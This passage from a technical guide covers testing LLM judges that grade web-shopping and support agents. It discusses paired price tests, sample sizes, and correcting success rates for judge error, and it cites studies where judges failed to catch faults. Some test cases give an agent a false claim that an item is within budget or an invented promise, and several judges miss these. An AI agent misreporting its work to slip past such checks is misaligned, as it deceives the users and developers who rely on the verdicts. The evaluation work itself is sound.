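Using code for the numeric comparison inside a flexible judge avoids both problems. The model can recognize a price in any wording or format, and it passes only the number and its unit to the program. The program then tests a condition that many products can satisfy, instead of looking for one expected answer. For *ComboShoppingBench*, Li and colleagues found one workable basket per task to make sure that a solution existed, but kept it out of the evaluation. Of the 1,729 answers that passed every check, 33.1% had no product in common with that basket and only 7.2% matched it exactly, so a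 rule requiring it would have rejected the other 92.8%. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde use an exact-cart test, which is fair only because their simulated customer wants those particular products and no others.

Strict rules can also distort a judge's measured accuracy. On the OSWorld tasks, the official program counted 28 of *VeriCUA*'s passes as false positives. According to the paper, the program was wrong about roughly 18 of them.

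The limit stays fixed in code even when a model extracts the number. When a request in *ComboShoppingBench* gives a budget of "around" some amount, the program accepts payments within roughly 15% of a target, a range based on a survey of 35 people. Only 49% of the agents' baskets fell inside that range, and 36% fell below it. Li and colleagues treat a much cheaper basket as a failure because it may mean lower quality or fewer items. But some users would be glad to save the money, and a separate check already covers whether the basket suits the request. If the developers kept the extracted baskets, they could remove the lower bound and redo every budget check without calling a model again.

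## Testing a judge for numeric errors

A paired test shows whether a judge applies a numeric limit correctly. The tester makes copies of one attempt that differ only in the number the limit applies to, then checks whether the verdict changes when that number crosses the limit. The original should be an attempt that people agree succeeded, so that the changed number is the only reason to reject a copy.

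For a limit of $50, four prices and two wordings give eight cases:

| Price of the item in the cart | "under $50" | "at most $50" |
|---|---|---|
| $49.99 | pass | pass |
| $50.00 | fail | pass |
| $50.01 | fail | fail |
| $54.99 | fail | fail |

At $50.00, the trajectory is the same in both columns and only the user's request differs. A judge that gives the same verdict for both requests has failed to distinguish "under" from "at most".

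A judge that passes a $50.01 item when the limit is $50 may only be rounding, which matters little to most users. Passing a $54.99 item is a more serious error, and a tester who finds it can raise the price until the judge rejects the item. For instance, a judge that passes $54.99 but rejects $55.01 may be applying a 10% tolerance.

Ratings and sizes need their own boundary values:

| Request | Should pass | Should fail |
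|---|---|---|
| at least 4.5 stars | 4.5 and 4.6 | 4.4 and 4.45 |
| above 4.5 stars | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| US size 9 to 10.5 | 9 and 10.5 | 8.5 and 11 |
| at least 500 ml, on a page that uses US fluid ounces | 17 fl oz (503 ml) | 16 fl oz (473 ml) |

The 4.45 rating tests whether a judge compares the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. A 16.9-ounce bottle would be a poor test because it converts to 499.8 ml, but shops normally sell it as 500 ml.

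Several test cases should involve units. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 verdicts by each of three older models on math answers, in which every error involved units. The false positive rate was 15% for Gemma-2-27b and 4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the false negative rate was 10% for GPT-4o.

### Changing the number everywhere

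The price may appear on the product page, in the cart, in the agent's notes and in its final answer. If the tester changes only one of these, the judge may reject the attempt because the numbers disagree, without checking the limit.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers edited 720 solutions to math problems and asked three models whether to accept them. When the researchers changed a number in the middle of a solution, acceptance stayed at 92% to 98%. When they changed only the final answer, acceptance fell to 18% with one judge, 34% with another and 71% with the third. The first two judges' verdicts depended mostly on whether the answer agreed with the steps before it.

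A basic paired test should therefore change every copy of the price. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) applies this rule to questions about documents. A model chooses one decisive value and rewrites every passage that states or implies it, and the edit must then pass five validation checks. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes edits that shift a number in an agent's action by some offset. Random changes aren't enough for a budget test, which also has to control which side of the limit the new number falls on.

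The cleanest way to make the edit is to change the price in a copy of the shop and replay the agent's recorded actions. The shop then generates consistent pages and totals. The tester has to confirm that the agent ends up with the same product, because a new price can move an item in a sorted list.

If a language model makes the edits instead, people should review them. For *Time to REFLECT* (2026), two annotators checked that each edited run contained the intended failure, that the original didn't, and that the edit had introduced no other major failure. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing tool from RAND, a research organization, in which one model plans changes to an agent's transcript and another makes them. Reviewers had to correct at least one message in 14 of the 16 transcripts that were supposed to break a rule. The researchers attribute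 this mainly to the editing model's safety restrictions on harmful tasks, which shouldn't affect an edit to a price.

### Why the original attempt matters

A judge can seem to catch errors that it never saw. Mohammadi (2026) demonstrated this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. The study used 100 correct runs and 300 faulty versions of them. Each faulty version had a single fault, such as a wrong refund amount. One judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply.

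Four of the six kinds of fault left that reply unchanged. The judge still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind. It hadn't detected the faults, because its input was identical for the matching correct runs and it flagged those just as often.

Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the correct runs from the flag rate on their faulty versions. For a budget test, the equivalent is

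sensitivity to the limit = rejection rate over the limit − rejection rate within the limit.

If a judge rejects 45% of the over-budget versions and 40% of the matching versions within budget, the price changes its verdict in a net 5% of cases. Reporting only the 45% would make the judge look much better.

When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults of those four kinds and none of the 100 correct runs. When the model received every step but was told to judge only the reply, the paired difference fell from 100 points to 69. The tester should therefore record both what the judge receives and what it is told to check.

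### Format, position and the agent's claim

Once the basic test works, the tester can vary how the evidence appears without changing the price itself:

- **Format:** plain "$54.99", the same price with small raised cents, and the same price beside a "from $49.99" label.
- **Position:** on the last screen, in the middle of the attempt, and on an early screen that the judge may not receive.
- **Claim:** no mention of the price, an accurate statement that the item costs $54.99, and a false statement that it is within budget.

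Even trivial formatting changes can affect a judge. Dev and colleagues changed only the blank lines, spaces and indentation in some responses. In two of the three collections where they ran this test, judges scored lower on it, on average, than on any other test.

False claims need a separate test because a judge that checks every action can still overlook them. In one of Mohammadi's tests, the agent acted correctly but its reply contained one of four invented promises. The judge that had caught every fault in the unchanged replies flagged one of these promises every time, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 cases.

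Testing every combination of three formats, three positions and three claims with the eight price cases would take 216 runs for each original attempt. Changing one factor at a time takes 56, but position and claim are worth changing together because some judges accept a claim when they can't see the price. Adding the four combinations in which both differ from the starting version brings the total to 88.

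### Finding the step that failed

A wrong pass doesn't show which step went wrong. To find out, the tester can ask the judge's model four questions in separate calls:

1. Given only the user's request, what are the limit, the operator and the unit?
2. Given the screenshots that reached the judge, what does the item in the cart cost?
3. Given the correct price and limit, does the price satisfy the limit?
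4. Given the judge's usual input and instructions, did the attempt succeed?

The third question uses correct figures so that an earlier mistake can't affect the answer. In this constructed example, the user asked for an item under $50, the listed price is "from $49.99", and the item in the cart costs $54.99.

| Limit | Price | Comparison | Verdict | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under $50 | $54.99 | over | fail | no error found |
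| about $50 | $54.99 | over | pass | the judge loosened the limit |
| under $50 | $49.99 | over | pass | the judge used the listing price |
| under $50 | not visible | over | pass | the judge relied on the agent's claim or assumed a price |
| under $50 | $54.99 | within | pass | the model compared the numbers wrongly |
| under $50 | $54.99 | over | pass | the judge skipped the check or forgave the violation |
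| under $50 | $49.99 | over | fail | the judge misread the price but rejected the attempt for another reason |

An ordinary accuracy score would count the last row as correct.

These patterns suggest a cause but don't prove it, because a model may answer a narrow question correctly and still ignore the same point when it gives a full verdict. To confirm the cause, the tester can rerun the original judge with one correct fact added, such as "the item in the cart costs $54.99". If the judge now rejects the attempt, it probably failed to find or use the price. If it still passes the attempt, the tester can add the correct limit, and then the correct comparison.

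The tester should also save both the judge's written explanation and its final score, because a judge can do every numeric step correctly and still give the wrong score. Dev and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave scores that didn't match its own reasoning on one set of agent tasks, and they replaced it with another model.

### Reporting the results

The report should give wrong passes and wrong rejections separately for each margin, format and operator. Suppose a tester applies the eight price cases to 60 attempts and gets these invented results:

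| Price | Passed with "under $50" | Passed with "at most $50" |
|---|---|---|
| $49.99 | 57 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| $50.00 | 39 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| $50.01 | 30 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| $54.99 | 6 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

When the limit is "under $50", the judge wrongly passes 75 of the 180 items that break it, or 42%. It passes 65% of those at exactly $50.00 but only 10% of those at $54.99. The overall rate therefore depends on which prices the tester chose, and it is hard to interpret without a breakdown by price. Sasaki and colleagues used narrower groups of questions near the point where two quantities are equal, where models make more mistakes. Testers can likewise use narrower price groups near the limit when they report a judge's errors.

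Recording both verdicts for each pair can also help explain a judge's errors. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a small model's verdicts on 493 pairs of responses, one written to satisfy a requirement and one written to violate it. The model accepted only the satisfying response in 37.7% of pairs and only the violating response in 17.8%. In the rest, it accepted both or rejected both. In a budget test, accepting both prices suggests that the judge is lenient or overlooks the price, while rejecting both suggests that something other than the price is causing the rejections.

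The tester should run each case several times, because the same input can produce different verdicts, and should report how often the verdict changed and which versions of the model and software they used. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same prompt on newer software, its flag rates on the faults it couldn't see fell from 34–76% to 20–26%.

### How many cases are enough

Finding no wrong passes in a small test is weak evidence. If a judge's true false positive rate is f, the chance that it makes no wrong pass in n independent failed cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, that chance must be no more than 5% when f is 2%:

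0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

The tester therefore needs 149 cases with no wrong passes. If the judge makes one wrong pass, the tester needs 236. Showing that the wrong-pass rate is below 1% takes 299 cases with no wrong passes.

The cases have to be independent. Fifty prices pasted into one product page don't count as fifty cases, and neither do fifty runs of the same input, because the judge may misread that page every time. The tester needs about 150 different attempts, preferably from many shops. The result applies only to the kind of case tested, so setting a separate 2% bound for each of three formats under both wordings would require about 900 cases, or 150 for each of the six combinations.

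Measuring how often a judge rejects correct runs also requires enough cases. Mohammadi's stronger judge flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but the 95% interval for that rate, which he calculated by a slightly stricter method, still extends to 3.6%. If the true rate were 3.6% and 5% of all runs were faulty, almost half of the runs the judge flagged would be correct.

### Correcting a reported success rate

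A judge's known error rates can also help correct an agent's reported success rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

As in the earlier precision formula, s is the true success rate, f the false positive rate and m the false negative rate. The share of attempts that the judge passes is

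p = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f.

Solving for s gives

s = (p − f) / (1 − f − m).

With the rates that Rosset and colleagues measured for WebJudge on their first set of attempts, f is 0.22 and m is 0.33. If the judge passes 31% of an agent's attempts, then

s = (0.31 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22 − 0.33) = 0.09 / 0.45 = 0.20.

The reported 31% therefore implies a true success rate of 20%. With these error rates, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below 40% and too low when it is above 40%. For example, an agent that succeeded 60% of the time would have a reported rate of 49%.

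The corrected figure can be very uncertain. If a developer used those rates to correct WebJudge's verdicts on 1,000 new attempts, the 95% interval would be roughly 0% to 40% by Lee and colleagues' large-sample formula. Most of that uncertainty arises because the first set has only 59 failures for measuring the false positive rate. Ten times as many labels would narrow the interval to about 11% to 29%.

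The correction makes less difference with an accurate judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviewers had made similar criticisms. The judge recognized 87.1% of similar pairs and 96.8% of dissimilar ones. When it called about 20% of pairs similar, the correction changed that figure by less than a percentage point. But if it had called only 5% similar, the same formula would have given about 2%.

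The correction applies only to the overall rate, so it doesn't fix wrong labels in a set of training examples. Error rates from the paired tests shouldn't be used in the formula, because those tests contain far more near misses than an agent's ordinary attempts.

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by 1 − f − m, which is close to zero when a judge is only slightly better than guessing, so small errors in f or m produce large errors in the result. Having too few labels also causes large errors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one set of corrections relied on only three labeled examples of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

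A more serious problem is that the error rates may change. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when an agent's success rate differs from that in the labeled sample, provided that f and m stay the same. On Rosset and colleagues' second set, WebJudge's f was 0.40 and its m was 0.12. About 16% of those attempts had succeeded, but the published rates imply that WebJudge passed about 48%. Correcting that figure with the rates from the first set gives 57%, which is even further from 16%.

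The judge's error rates can also change for a single agent if near misses become a larger share of the agent's failures, as in the earlier training example. There the judge eventually passed 44% of attempts. Correcting that figure with the original error rates would give an estimated success rate of 49%, when the true rate was still 20%.

Comparing two models adds another risk, because the judge's error rates can differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large to judge two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The shared rates made the comparison worse because the judge was much worse at assessing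 Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

Fiedler got better results with a method that makes an estimate from human labels of each model's own answers, then refines it with the judge's other verdicts. This method put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, which was too much. For web agents, the equivalent is to label a fresh random sample from each agent, and again after further training.

### A quality check that flagged nothing

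The correction can't recover anything from a judge that never reports a problem. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case in an agent that takes food and drink orders by chat. They tested the agent with generated conversations for a Singapore coffee brand and compared its automatic quality check with a human review of the full transcripts.

In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems and the check caught two, or 22%. With so few problems, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the check flagged none. The title refers to a rough estimate of 18% across several batches.

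The judge detected many of the problems. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of these notes described defects in the cart or in how the agent handled order confirmation. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, and it marked 113 of the 114 as brand-voice problems. The final check ignored those scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so none of the 125 notes led to a failure. A paired test therefore has to follow the result through to the decision that developers use.

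Zhang and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the share of conversations with defects rather than to the share of successes. If a check flags 10% of conversations, catches 20% of the defective ones and never flags a good one, the true defect rate is 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%. If it also wrongly flags 5% of good conversations, the estimate falls to 33%. If the check flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less, no matter how many defects people find.

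The researchers present the 50% and 33% as illustrations. They never measured how often the check flagged good conversations, and their 20% applies to recurring problems, not individual conversations. They also studied only one agent, and they deliberately chose test conversations that included many situations the check handled badly. Wrong prices and totals were among the errors the check rarely caught, because the judge didn't compare the amount the agent quoted with the contents of the cart.
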